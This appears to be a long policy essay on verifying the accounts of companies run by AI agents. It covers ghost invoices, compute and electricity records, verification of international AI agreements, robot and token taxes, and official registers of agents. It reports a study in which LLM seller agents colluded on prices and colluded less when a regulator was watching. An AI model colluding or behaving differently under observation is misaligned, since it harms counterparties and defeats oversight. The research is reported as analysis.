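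In 2015, 4.7% of the firms that could have used ghost invoices did, and the invoices made up an average of 14.1% of their purchases by value. The true figures are higher, because these count only the ghost firms that the authority had identified. The customers were mostly established businesses, and larger firms were more likely to use ghost invoices. This is evidence against the idea that a large staff prevents tax fraud, although a few people in an accounts department may be able to arrange false invoices without telling anyone else.

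A bank record is harder to fake than an invoice because someone has to move the money. Ecuadorian firms had to pay invoices of $5,000 or more through the financial system, and ghost invoices clustered just below that amount, evidently because the firms were avoiding the bank. But a bank transfer can still be part of a fraud. The $3 million for the cousin's consultancy went through a bank, and the cousin could later return some of it to the owner.

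The tax authority had more success when it questioned specific invoices. It told over 1,500 firms which deductions to remove. Many firms again ignored the notices, but those that responded increased their tax by more than $44,000 on average, and together they reported $20.6 million more within three months. Firms find it harder to replace a particular deduction after the authority has rejected it than to invent extra administrative costs.

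The authority found ghost firms partly by looking for companies that appeared as large suppliers in other firms' records but reported little or no income. It then tried to contact these companies, and listed them as ghosts if it couldn't find them at their address and they didn't answer emails. AI agents could make this contact test much easier to pass, because an agent can answer emails, file monthly returns and maintain a convincing website for a company that does no work. The authority could still detect a ghost from its tax returns if it declared too little income, but the firm might operate long enough to issue many more invoices.

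### What computing and electricity can show

A company run by AI agents needs computing, so its supplier's bills are roughly equivalent to a payroll. Suppose the two-person company tells an auditor that it spent $15 million on AI services, but the provider confirms only $200,000 when she asks. The owner would then have to explain the difference.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a paper on regulating AI developers, points out that cloud companies already collect data on their customers' use of computing in order to bill them and manage their own machines. The companies could use this data to check what a customer has told the government, and could probably tell whether the customer was training an AI model or running one. The paper suggests that, to protect privacy, they give regulators general usage figures on request and keep the details confidential unless an investigation needs them.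 Customers could evade such checks by splitting their work between several providers, so the providers would have to report in a standard form that lets regulators add up the figures.

Computing bills have some of the same weaknesses as payroll. An owner who wants his company to look busy could run agents on pointless tasks, although he would have to pay for them. The bill also doesn't show whether the agents were designing products or writing fake invoices. If the company runs an open-weight model itself, there is no AI provider for outsiders to ask.

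*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) notes that cloud companies know what a customer ordered but have trouble verifying what it is for. Some sell "confidential computing", which makes it technically impossible for them to look at the customer's data. AI providers can know far more because they receive the text that agents send.

Electricity records reveal even less about an ordinary company. If the company rents its computing, the data centre's meter combines its power use with that of thousands of other customers. The utility's records are more useful when the company under investigation owns the data centre.

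### Six ways to check an agreement on AI

Governments that want to limit dangerous AI would face the verification problem on a much larger scale, because each would need to know whether the others were cheating. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) examines how governments could check compliance with rules on projects that use thousands of AI chips for months. It proposes six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others.

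Three of the layers use equipment. Security features inside the chips could record what the chips compute, and might eventually leave the smallest margin of error. But the chips' makers or owners could sabotage these features, and existing chips may need replacing. Network taps could intercept the data passing between chips, although the strongest versions need redesigned hardware. Inspectors could also use sensors such as power meters to estimate how much computing a data centre did in total, and compare this with what its owner declared.

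A few standard meters might be enough to measure a whole data centre's electricity use, but the total would include cooling and other equipment. Measuring each chip separately is more accurate but could require altering thousands of servers. Baker and colleagues therefore think external devices are best suited to agreements that can tolerate a small amount of undeclared computing.

The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence agencies. They depend on people and need little new technology, so governments could start using them quickly. Large AI projects have many potential informants. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini.

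Baker and colleagues suggest that all staff regularly visit an office that the inspectors control, so that their employer couldn't tell who had reported something. There, employees could read what their employer had declared about their work and say whether it was true. Interviews might also catch people who were trying to hide a violation, if their stories didn't match. But Baker and colleagues think it's unclear how well either method would work, since a government might involve only a few loyal people in the violation.

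They list which employees would know about each kind of violation. Every list includes the officials who ordered the violation and anyone who helped fool the monitoring equipment.

| Violation | Others who would know |
|---|---|
| False statements about a declared AI project | Its researchers and engineers |
| A secret project in a known data centre | Researchers and engineers, and the people who manage the computers |
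| A secret data centre | All of these, plus builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers of chips and energy, and finance and legal staff |

A secret data centre would involve many outside companies and might show up in satellite images. But if an organization lied about a declared project, for example by claiming that a model had passed a safety test, perhaps only people inside the organization would know. If inspectors' equipment failed to detect the lie, or somebody had tampered with it, inspectors would need one of those people to tell them.

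Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken the layers that depend on people. They think leaders, data-centre workers and people who oversee AI systems may remain even if AI replaces the engineers. Data-centre workers could still reveal a secret building but would probably know nothing about a faked safety test. Leaders might know about the test because they had ordered it. Automation would therefore remove witnesses to the violations outsiders are least likely to notice.

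The equipment also relies on people, because anyone who wanted to tamper with chips or sensors would need skilled helpers, each of whom might inform on the project. Baker and colleagues mention financial audits as another source of evidence, and note that documents are harder to forge when employees might expose the forgery. A company's records therefore become less trustworthy when it loses its witnesses.

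*Verification for International AI Governance* concludes that governments could probably verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Even then, chips and meters would show only what computers did. A tax inspector would still need another way to find out whether a consultancy had earned its fee.

### When agents also run the counterparties

Counterparties' employees can testify about what they saw. But suppose the cousin's consultancy is also run by AI agents. Its agents send invoices, the company's agents pay them, and the two companies' books match. How much the matching books prove depends on who controls the two companies and whether the same thing could have misled both sets of agents.

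If one person owns both a company and its supplier, their records aren't independent, even if their AI agents run on different models. The owner can instruct both sets of agents to record the same false sale. The owner could even set up 20 suppliers that confirm each other's invoices, at little cost and with no employees who might object. An inspector would need evidence the owner doesn't control, such as a bank transfer, a delivery by an outside carrier, or tax the supplier paid.

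If the companies have different owners but their agents are copies of one model, the records are still useful against deliberate fraud. In the VAT example, the shop's owner wants his $570 credit whichever model keeps his books. Using the same model mainly weakens the protection against mistakes. Suppose each company's agent misreads one invoice in 100. If their mistakes were independent, both would misread the same invoice once in 10,000. If each agent shares half of its mistakes with the other, both misread the same invoice once in 200. A forged document that fools one agent will probably fool the other.

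Companies may not know how similar their agents are. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* compared a model from Google with one from Writer, another developer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the models. An auditor who relied on the developers' names would have treated the two models as separate checks.

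Agents with different owners might also collude. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) put AI agents in a simulated market as buyers and sellers, and let the sellers message each other once per round. The sellers tended to collude, and mixing models from different developers didn't always reduce collusion. They colluded less when a regulator was watching and more when they were under pressure to make profits. But these sellers all stood to gain from high prices, whereas a buyer and a seller in the middle of a VAT chain have opposing interests, so their agents have less reason to agree on a false invoice.

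| Who keeps the two sets of books | Does a match help to rule out a mistake? | Does a match help to rule out fraud? |
|---|---|---|
| People at companies with different owners | Yes | Yes, if one side would lose from the lie |
| Different AI models, different owners | Yes, but probably less | Yes, if one side would lose from the lie |
| Copies of one model, different owners | Only a little | Yes, if one side would lose from the lie |
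| Any models, one owner | Depends on the models | No |

An inspector therefore needs to know who owns each company more than which models they use. A bank usually asks who owns a company when it opens an account, and an AI provider might notice that one person pays for both companies' agents. But the cousin owns the consultancy in his own name and may pay its bills himself, so neither would see a connection. The inspector would have to trace the $3 million out of the consultancy's account and see whether any of it went back to the other company's owner.

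## Robot taxes as a source of information

Banks and suppliers can tell an inspector what a company paid for, but nobody regularly reports to the state how much of the company's work its AI agents do. A robot tax, meaning any tax on automation or on using AI in place of workers, might produce such reports, because a firm that owes the tax has to declare what it automates.

Most supporters of robot taxes want to replace the revenue that governments lose when wages disappear, or to slow automation, rather than to gather information. A single tax can't serve all three aims well. A tax that stopped automation completely would raise no money, and one that charged every firm the same amount would raise money but give the state no information.

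### Four designs

Under a levy on machines, a firm pays a fixed amount for each robot or AI agent. Under a deemed wage, a firm that has replaced a worker pays tax on an assumed wage, as if it still employed the worker. A government can also withdraw tax relief for automation, or it can tax computing by the number of operations a machine performs or the number of tokens an AI provider bills.

| Design | Revenue | Effect on automation | What the state would learn |
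|---|---|---|---|
| Levy on each machine | Depends on how firms count their machines | Discourages it, or leads firms to use fewer, larger machines | The number of machines the firm declares |
| Deemed wage for each displaced worker | Little from new firms, which have displaced nobody | Discourages layoffs, but not starting a firm without staff | Which jobs the firm used to have |
| Loss of tax relief | Some, from profitable firms | Discourages it slightly | Less than before, because firms stop claiming the relief |
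| Charge on tokens or computing | Grows with the use of AI | Small at low rates | What the provider sold, and to whom if the law requires it to say |

Withdrawing tax relief for machines is the worst robot tax design for gathering information. A firm that claims a tax credit for a machine has to tell the tax authority about it, and has no reason to do so once the credit is gone. The state can therefore learn more from a subsidy than from a tax, although a subsidy gives firms a reason to exaggerate.

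The information a robot tax provides also depends on who pays it. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the legal taxpayer could be the AI developer, the cloud company, the data centre's operator or the firm that uses the AI. A tax on data centres may raise a lot of money, but it doesn't show the state which companies have replaced their bookkeepers with AI.

### Brussels, Bill Gates and South Korea

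In May 2016 Mady Delvaux, a member of the European Parliament from Luxembourg, drafted a request for the European Commission to propose laws on robotics. The *Draft Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules* (2016) would have made firms disclose how many "smart robots" they used, how much they saved in social security contributions by using robots instead of people, and how much of their revenue came from robotics and AI. The draft said these disclosures might be needed for taxation, but it didn't propose a robot tax.

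All three figures would have come from the firm alone. The savings would have been especially hard to check, because they are the contributions the firm would have paid for people it didn't employ. The draft also required a smart robot to have a "physical support", so a company with 200 AI agents and no machinery could truthfully have reported that it had no robots. The company would still have had to estimate how much of its revenue came from AI.

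The committee left the disclosure duty out of the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), which suggested examining a tax on robots' work to pay for retraining. The full Parliament rejected the tax suggestion on 16 February 2017 by 302 votes to 288, with 22 abstentions, according to Basic Income News (2017). The resolution it adopted, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), only asks the Commission to study how automation might affect social security. *Korea takes first step to introduce 'robot tax'* (Yoon, 2017) reported that the resolution opposed a robot tax, but the resolution leaves the idea out.

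Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates proposed a robot tax the same week. He said that a factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, and that if a robot does the same work, "you'd think that we'd tax the robot at a similar level" (Morris 2017, *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*). Gates wanted to slow automation at least temporarily and to fund other kinds of jobs, according to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the argument "profoundly misguided".

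South Korea's 2017 cut to a subsidy for automation is sometimes called the first robot tax. The subsidy let firms subtract between 3% and 7% of their spending on automation equipment from their corporate tax bill. It was due to expire at the end of the year, and as Yoon reported, the government proposed to extend it to 2019 at rates up to two percentage points lower. Large firms' credit fell from 3% to 1% and medium-sized firms' from 5% to 3%, while small firms kept 7%, according to The Korea Times' *Don't tax the robot* (2025). Firms therefore still got more relief than if the government had let the subsidy expire.

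Even this change didn't last. The Nation Thailand's *Korea to raise tax credit rate for corporate facility investments, R&D* reports that the lower rate had coincided with weak investment, and that the finance ministry planned to raise it to 2% for large firms. Deloitte's *Survey of Global Investment and Innovation Incentives* (2020) confirms that the increase applied to investments made in 2020. In 2021 the government merged the credit into a general investment tax credit.

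### The proposals of 2025 and 2026

Lawmakers' attention has since moved from robots to AI companies. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options for American governments. Only four are automation taxes on employers, including a robot tax and a layoff tax. Another 12 are taxes on data centres and chips.

The most detailed recent bill is the AI Tax and Work Protection Act, which Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced in the summer of 2026. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, explains that major AI companies would pay the greater of 2% of the value of their tokens and 3% of their revenue from AI services. The rates would rise if unemployment went above 5%, and the money would fund jobs in areas such as construction and child care. Casar argues that such a tax would raise money even if layoffs came before AI companies made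 a profit, according to Common Dreams' *Progressives Demand AI Tax to Prevent 'Great Depression Levels of Unemployment'*.

Senator Bernie Sanders would go much further, with a 50% tax that AI companies would pay in their own shares. Reason's highly critical article *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) reports that the tax would apply to companies with gross receipts of at least $200 million and would put government representatives on their boards. Directors can see a company's internal accounts, so the government might learn more this way than from any tax return. But it would learn about companies that make AI and its equipment, not about a drug seller that uses AI.

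Gates now wants a tax on tokens as well as robots. Delaware's draft law for companies run by AI agents includes an annual tax.

Other bills would collect information without a tax. Under the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, major companies and federal agencies would have to send the Department of Labor reports on the layoffs that AI had caused. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley announced it in November 2025 (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, *Warner, Hawley to Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Track Number of Jobs Lost*, 2025). According to MeriTalk, the reports would be quarterly and also cover hiring, retraining and jobs left unfilled because of AI. A bipartisan group introduced a House version in June 2026 (Office of Rep. Steven Horsford, *Horsford Introduces Legislation to Protect Workers from AI-Driven Layoffs*, 2026).

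The tax bills and the layoff-reporting bills were still proposals when Osmonbekov described them in September 2026. Any that haven't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

The layoff reports would help economists more than inspectors. Laid-off workers can confirm that they lost their jobs, but often not whether AI was the reason. A company that wants to impress investors may blame AI for layoffs it would have made anyway, and one that fears bad publicity may blame the economy. New York has asked a similar question since March 2025, through a checkbox on the notices firms must file before mass layoffs, and no company ticked it in the first months. The reports would also be of little use for checking a company that starts with two employees, since it has nobody to lay off and is probably too small to count as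 a major company.

In March 2026 Warner and other senators also asked for federal labour surveys to include more questions about AI (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The added questions could produce better statistics, but the survey agencies keep individual firms' answers confidential, so a tax inspector couldn't use them to check a return.

### How much revenue depends on wages

Ramzanali cites an estimate that about three-quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. In fiscal 2025, payroll taxes brought in about a third of federal revenue and the individual income tax about half, while the corporate income tax brought in less than a tenth. If that estimate is right, roughly four-fifths of individual income tax comes from work, and the rest from investments and other sources.

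Suppose the company with 200 employees pays them $15 million a year. The company and its workers owe about $2.3 million in payroll taxes, and the workers owe income tax too. If the company instead pays $15 million to an AI provider, the payroll and income taxes on those wages disappear. The company saves its half of the payroll taxes, about $1.15 million, which raises its profit by that amount and its federal corporate tax by about $240,000. The provider might owe tax on its profit, but Ramzanali notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they aren't profitable.

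The House bill's starting rate of 3% would raise $450,000 from this $15 million, about a fifth of the lost payroll taxes. Replacing all of them would take a rate of about 15%. A government that mainly wants revenue will therefore want a high rate, but a high rate gives firms more reason to hide the AI they use.

### What economists recommend

Economists usually advise against taxing machines, because it makes firms produce less than they could with the same resources. In the standard theory, a government should let firms produce as efficiently as possible and then tax people's incomes and spending.

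In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles find that a temporary tax on robots can be worthwhile. In their model, robots replace workers who do routine jobs, and older routine workers can't retrain. The government would like to compensate them, but the income tax can't vary by occupation. A robot tax helps by keeping up demand for routine workers, and so their wages. Younger people can choose other occupations, so once the older workers retire, the best robot tax is zero.

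Costinot and Werning reach a similarly modest result in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* (2023). They derive a formula that uses evidence of how a technology changes wages at different income levels to calculate the best tax on it. For industrial robots, the formula gives a tax of 1% to 3.7% of the robots' value. They also show that the best tax can fall as automation spreads, even if inequality rises.

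The House bill's starting rates fall within this range, but the range was estimated for factory robots and may not apply to AI. A tax this low is meant to slow automation slightly and would replace only part of the revenue from payroll taxes.

In both papers' models, a robot tax is useful because the government doesn't know enough about workers but does know how many robots each firm buys. The assumption that it can count robots is reasonable for industrial robots, which are expensive and have manufacturers and serial numbers. It is much less reasonable for AI agents, because a firm can start and stop a thousand copies in a minute. The models therefore don't support using the tax to find out how much firms automate, because they assume the government already knows this.

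Korinek and Lockwood consider a more extreme future in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026). Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, a paper in favour of token taxes, report a formula from their work for the largest share of a country's income that a government can raise by taxing labour:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share of income, and ε measures how much the taxable labour base responds to tax. If ε is 0.5 and labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, the maximum falls from 46% to 18% of national income.

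Korinek and Lockwood recommend relying more on consumption taxes while labour's share is falling, since people will still buy things even if they earn less from work. Consumption taxes, unlike taxes on capital, don't discourage saving and investment. But they may fail if AI eventually does nearly all work, according to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026). In the most extreme scenario, AI systems also consume most of what the economy produces, so taxing what people buy would leave most consumption untaxed. Governments would then have to tax the AI systems themselves as capital.

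### Ten robots, a thousand or none

Suppose the two-person company uses AI to process 1,000 invoices a day, work that would otherwise take ten clerks, and Congress has introduced a levy of $7,650 a year per robot, equal to the payroll taxes on a $50,000 wage. The company's software starts a new copy of an AI model for each invoice and shuts it down when the invoice is done. The owner could count the company's robots on the tax form in at least three ways.

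| How the company counts | Robots declared | Annual levy |
|---|---|---|
| One for each clerk's job | 10 | $76,500 |
| One for each copy it starts in a day | 1,000 | $7.65 million |
| None, because it regards the system as ordinary software | 0 | $0 |

None of these answers is clearly a lie. Lawmakers could choose a definition, but each has problems. Counting clerks' jobs requires somebody to decide how many people would have done work that no person ever did. Counting copies makes the tax depend on how the engineers built the software. If they had one agent process all 1,000 invoices in turn, the company would owe $7,650, whereas an employer can't combine human clerks to reduce its payroll tax.

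The deemed wage has the same problem. A company that fired ten clerks last year has payroll records of their jobs, but a new company has none, so it would pay either nothing or an amount based on a guess.

Tokens and operations are easier for software to count, but they don't measure work consistently either. Irwin and colleagues note that the number of tokens in a sentence depends on the AI model and the language. In their example, a developer improves its model so that it writes the same website code with half as many operations. The tax on operations would halve, although the AI did the same work. They therefore consider tokens more stable, but a model may also use many hidden tokens to reason before it answers.

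Price is the best of these measures for an inspector because both the buyer and the seller record it. The House bill uses the value of tokens or the revenue from AI services, so nobody has to decide what counts as one agent. But if the provider halves its prices, the state will see half as much spending on AI even though the agents do the same work.

### Who could confirm the figure

Workers can confirm what their employer reports about their wages, but no one outside the organization can confirm how many robots it reports for a robot tax. If the owner declares ten robots when the law's definition would count 1,000, no one else has a record that shows the error.

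The cloud company that supplies the computing could be the second party. Irwin and colleagues want cloud companies to check how many tokens AI developers process on their machines and report the total to the government. If a cloud company couldn't verify the number, it would use an average for that type of model, much as Norway taxes oil companies on a standard price. If that failed too, outside auditors would examine the developer's model directly.

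Irwin and colleagues rate the token tax as highly auditable, but say that the first two of these checks are unsolved problems, so inspectors would currently need access to the model itself. A developer could under-report tokens or run a cheaper model than it claimed. The standard rate would bring in money, but it would replace the missing information with an average. If the developer also owns the cloud, as Google does, both reports come from the same company.

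Their proposal would also leave out the firms that matter most here. Following Korinek and Lockwood, they would tax only AI services sold to final consumers, since taxing what businesses buy would distort production. A company that buys AI agents to pay its invoices would therefore owe no token tax on them, and the state would get no report. A value-added tax avoids this conflict because businesses pay the tax on their purchases and then claim it back, and the claim leaves a record.

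The income tax could provide a similar check in the United States. A profitable company wants to deduct the $15 million it pays for AI because each dollar deducted saves it 21 cents in federal tax. A provider that owes a tax of 3% of its revenue would save three cents for each dollar of sales it didn't report. If the provider had to name its business customers and report what they paid, the tax authority could compare those payments with the customers' deductions. The large AI developers also have thousands of employees, any of whom might reveal hidden sales.

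If the customer paid the tax instead of the provider, the check would get weaker as the tax rose. Deducting a dollar of AI spending saves a profitable company 21 cents in corporate tax, so with a 3% tax on that spending, it would still save 18 cents by declaring it. At any rate above 21%, it would save money by hiding the spending or describing it as something else. Companies without profits have even less reason to declare it, since a deduction doesn't save them any tax this year. Disallowing the deduction for AI would weaken the check further, because every company would then prefer to call its agents "consulting" or "office software".

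Since a low tax gives better information than a high one, a state that wants only information could set the rate at zero and still require the reports. An AI provider would send the tax authority one annual total for each business customer, much as firms now report what they pay contractors. This would cost providers something, but it would reveal far less about a customer than its activity log would. It would also give an auditor a figure to check the customer's accounts against.

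Such reports would miss agents that companies buy through somebody else. A company may subscribe to a bookkeeping service that runs on another firm's AI model. The AI provider would report the bookkeeping service as its customer and might never learn who the service's own customers were. The law could make resellers report too, but somebody would have to decide how much AI a product must contain before its seller has to report.

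A token tax would be harder to enforce on foreign providers. Irwin and colleagues argue that the tax should follow the customer rather than the data centre, so that an AI company couldn't avoid it by moving its servers abroad. But the customer could open an affiliate in another country and have the bill sent there. The American tax authority can't easily force a provider with no American business to report its sales. If the customer deducted the payment, the authority would see it, but would have only the customer's word for what it bought. Countries that tried to tax American providers might also face retaliation, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that kept their taxes on digital companies.

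A company that runs an open-weight model on its own computers has no AI provider to report on it. A high token tax would encourage more companies to switch to such models, and the state would lose the reports it had been getting from their providers. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international register of advanced chips, together with security features that would let outsiders verify how companies use the chips. These measures could reveal a large private data centre. But a two-person company might need only a few machines, and the state would have to ask its owner which agents ran on them.

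## Official registers of AI agents

Agent registration is a legal duty to enter AI agents, and those responsible for them, in an official register. With such a register, an inspector could look up which agents a company runs and who is responsible for them, without relying on the owner. How much the inspector would learn depends on what the entries contain and whether anyone checks them.

### What an entry could contain

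Suppose the two-person company had to register the agent that pays its invoices.

| Entry | Example | Who besides the owner could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | Agent 0117 | The register, which issues the number |
| Model and version | A named model, June release | The AI provider, unless the company runs the model itself |
| Operator | The two-person company | The company register |
| Answerable person | The owner | The owner only, though an identity check could show that he exists |
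| Permissions | May pay invoices of up to $100,000 | The bank, if it enforces the limit |
| Accounts | The company's business account | The bank |

The owner would supply nearly all the information in an official register of AI agents. Banks and AI providers could confirm parts of it, but only if the law required someone to ask them.

The entry might help to show what the owner knew, but not whether the cousin's consultancy did any work for its $250,000 instalments. If the owner raised the agent's limit to $300,000 the day before the first payment, the register would hold a dated record of the change, which he couldn't delete. He would struggle to claim that the agent had acted without him.

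### From identifiers to registers

Much of the current thinking builds on work that Alan Chan and colleagues began in 2024. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposed attaching an identifier to an agent's important outputs, such as purchases. The identifier could link to an "agent card" describing the underlying model, the agent's goals, tools and permissions, and the people and companies involved. A regulator who received reports of a scam could match the identifier on a payment to the card, then ask the deployer (the company that runs the agent for its user) to investigate the agent or shut it down.

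Agents also start other agents, which makes them harder to trace. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes linking each agent's ID to the ID of the agent that created it. In one example, a scammer's agent starts sub-agents at several AI companies to phone victims. The telephone company records an ID for each call, and the police follow the links back to the original agent and its user. According to the paper, the police could probably trace the calls through internet addresses anyway, so IDs might only save time. The paper recommends limited experiments in which deployers, rather than a government, issue the IDs.

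*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes linking an agent to a legal identity and issuing certificates of the agent's properties. It describes a hypothetical company run by agents, each with at least one human who can answer for its actions. At the company with 200 agents and two people, the owner could presumably name himself as the responsible human for every agent.

Legal scholars have turned these ideas into proposals for official registers. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, want a national register of companies that AI agents run, which would work roughly as follows:

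1. The company registers its human owners and a public key, a number that lets anyone check its digital signature but not forge it.
2. The company gives each agent a credential that limits what it may deal in, how much it may commit and until when.
3. The agent signs a contract or payment with its credential.
4. The other party checks the signature and the limits against the register, which takes a fraction of a second.
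5. If the agent has exceeded its authority, the check fails, much as a card payment fails above the cardholder's limit.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Kevin Werbach's proposal for three levels of registration. The basic level gives an agent an identifier. The standard level also records its function, its responsible deployer, the data it may use and its degree of autonomy, in return for legal protections. The full level adds a bond and a procedure for resolving disputes. A customer cheated by the agent could claim against the bond even if the company had no other money. But the bond pays out after the harm, and the scheme does not stop a registered agent from departing from its registered function.

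### What governments and standards bodies have done

The European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robotics, which predates today's AI agents, called for an EU register of advanced robots, where necessary for specific categories. It asked the Commission to decide which robots to include and said a new EU agency could run the register. Like the disclosure duty in the 2016 draft, the register would probably have left out agents that are only software.

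The EU has no robot register, but its AI Act requires providers of listed high-risk systems to register them, and public authorities that use such systems to register that use. *Law at the Speed of AI* describes this as a first step that records only the existence of a system and its provider. A provider could therefore register a hiring tool once, even if a thousand employers were running copies of it. An agent that pays invoices probably wouldn't need to be registered.

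Since March 2022, a company in China whose recommendation algorithm could influence public opinion or mobilise people has had to file it with the internet regulator within ten working days of launch. The filing gives the algorithm's type, its field of use and the company's own assessment of it. In 2023 China extended the duty to generative AI services that could have the same effects. These filings also describe a service, not the agents that a customer runs with it. A newer Chinese standard for connecting agents to each other includes a unified system for managing their identities, according to Biometric Update's *‘Age of agentics’ prompts flurry of tools for governance, accountability*.

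Elsewhere, standards bodies are at an early stage. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began an initiative on agents in February 2026. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* lists research on agents' security and identity among the initiative's three priorities, and Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* predicts voluntary, industry-led guidelines. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no technical standard that covers a delegation from start to finish. At the two-person company, such a standard would have to cover the chain from the owner to the purchasing agent, then to the payments agent and any sub-agent it starts.

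A World Bank assessment, reported in Biometric Update's *Digital ID cannot yet establish what AI agents are authorized to do*, found that national ID systems are strong at authenticating the person who approves an AI agent's action, only partly able to establish on whose behalf the agent acts, and weak at proving that someone may represent a company. A way to confirm that a specific action falls within an agent's authority is still "to be built". The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, has set up a group to work on this. The group was due to hold its first in-person meeting in Paris on 30 November.

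Estonia narrowed its plan for a register of AI agents within months. In June 2026 its prime minister backed official identities for agents acting for people or companies, with recorded limits such as viewing data only or spending up to a fixed sum (ERR News, *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, 2026). By autumn the government had made registration voluntary, limited each person to one agent, and dropped companies from the first stage, which would exclude the company with 200 agents. ERR News' *Experts consider Estonia's plan to register AI agents dangerous* reports that Cybernetica, a company that helped build Estonia's digital state, objected that registration achieves nothing unless agents also get a secure way to prove their identity. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the cabinet still approved the bill on 12 November.

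Governments have moved faster to register their own agents. Singapore is building an internal register for its roughly 150,000 public officers, which will track who owns each agent and what it does (Malay Mail, *Singapore rolls out AI agent registry*, 2026). It is also considering whether it needs a national register, and is testing whether the internet's domain name system could identify agents instead (The Straits Times, *S’pore exploring adapting web domain name system to track AI agents*). The United Arab Emirates requires every federal agent to connect to a "control tower" that logs its actions (McMullen, *AI agents enter government, putting identity and accountability to the test*). If a central technology agency holds the record, an official elsewhere in government can't quietly rewrite it. But a reporter investigating the government as a whole still depends on what the government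 chooses to release.

### One agent or 20,000

Any register needs a rule for what counts as one agent. Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model that can direct up to 100 sub-agents on a complex task. If each of the 200 agents at the two-person company directed sub-agents in this way, the owner could count them in several ways on the registration form. The table assumes a registration fee of $10 per entry.

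| What counts as an agent | Entries | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| The company's whole system | 1 | $10 |
| Each job, such as paying invoices | 200 | $2,000 |
| Each sub-agent running at the busiest moment | 20,000 | $200,000 |

If the sub-agents shut down after each task and the company ran ten rounds of tasks a day, it would need 200,000 new entries daily. Most entries would describe software that had stopped running before anyone read them. A fee per entry would also push companies towards the first row, for the same reason that a tax per robot would.

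Copying and merging cause more trouble. Chan and colleagues suggest that an agent should keep its ID when its deployer saves and reloads it, but that if two copies continue separately, each should get a new ID linked to the original. Agents merged into one would also get a new ID, linked to each member of the group. These rules are sensible, but a user can get around them by pasting an old agent's history into a new one. An owner could do this to give an agent a new ID without its record of complaints. The deployer may also not notice that its customer has combined agents from two companies.

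Even honest firms may not know how many agents they run. The sponsors of the Stop Rogue AI Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced in September 2026, say organisations often can't tell how many unauthorised agents are running on their systems (IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI*). The bill would only direct NIST to write standards and guidance, although one sponsor said it "puts a driver's license on every AI agent".

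A register would need fewer entries if it listed a single public identifier for the company's system and let the company assign internal ones. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) describes how a global identifier could map to local ones that have meaning only within an organisation. But the company would then control the mapping. If an investigator asked which of the 20,000 sub-agents had paid the consultancy, the owner could name any of them, unless he had earlier given an outsider the hashes of his records.

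How much this matters depends on the register's purpose. Arbel and colleagues distinguish "thin" identity, which ties an agent's action to a human, from "thick" identity, which separates agents from one another by their goals. A state that wants to penalise agents themselves needs thick identity to find the right one. A tax inspector needs only thin identity, because she has to know who is responsible for the payment but not how many agents prepared it.

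Registering credentials would probably serve her purposes better than registering agents. Anything that can move money or sign a contract needs a credential, and a bank can count credentials, so a sub-agent that only spends four seconds summarising a contract needs no entry. This works only if agents can't share credentials. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends credentials that expire and that agents can't transfer. Under that rule, letting 100 sub-agents make payments would require 100 more credentials, but few companies have a good reason to do that.

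### What company registers got wrong

Britain's register of companies, Companies House, long accepted most filings without checking whether they were true. In 2013 the businessman Kevin Brewer registered a company with the government minister Vince Cable as a director, without Cable's knowledge, to show how easy it was. In 2018 Brewer became the first person convicted of filing false information with the register. The same year, the campaign group Global Witness found that the register listed about 4,000 company owners as under the age of two.

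In March 2024, Companies House gained stronger powers to question and reject filings. Since 18 November 2025, new directors have had to verify their identity, and existing ones had about a year to do the same. These checks should remove toddlers who are listed as directors. They don't establish that a director runs the company, since a real person can lend their name to somebody else.

By contrast, the United States in 2025 exempted domestic companies from the Corporate Transparency Act, under which the Treasury had expected more than 32 million companies to report their owners. Delaware also doesn't ask for an owner's name when someone forms a limited liability company. An agent register could therefore correctly identify a Delaware company as an agent's operator, but the inspector still wouldn't know who owned it. Arbel and colleagues propose requiring companies run by AI agents to disclose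 their owners and publicly record any change.

A register with false entries may also do more harm than no register, because people rely on it. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* describes TRUSTe, a firm that certified websites' privacy policies but often didn't check them. The websites it certified were significantly less trustworthy than those without a certificate, apparently because untrustworthy sites had more reason to seek one. An official register that didn't check what owners entered might also attract untrustworthy applicants.

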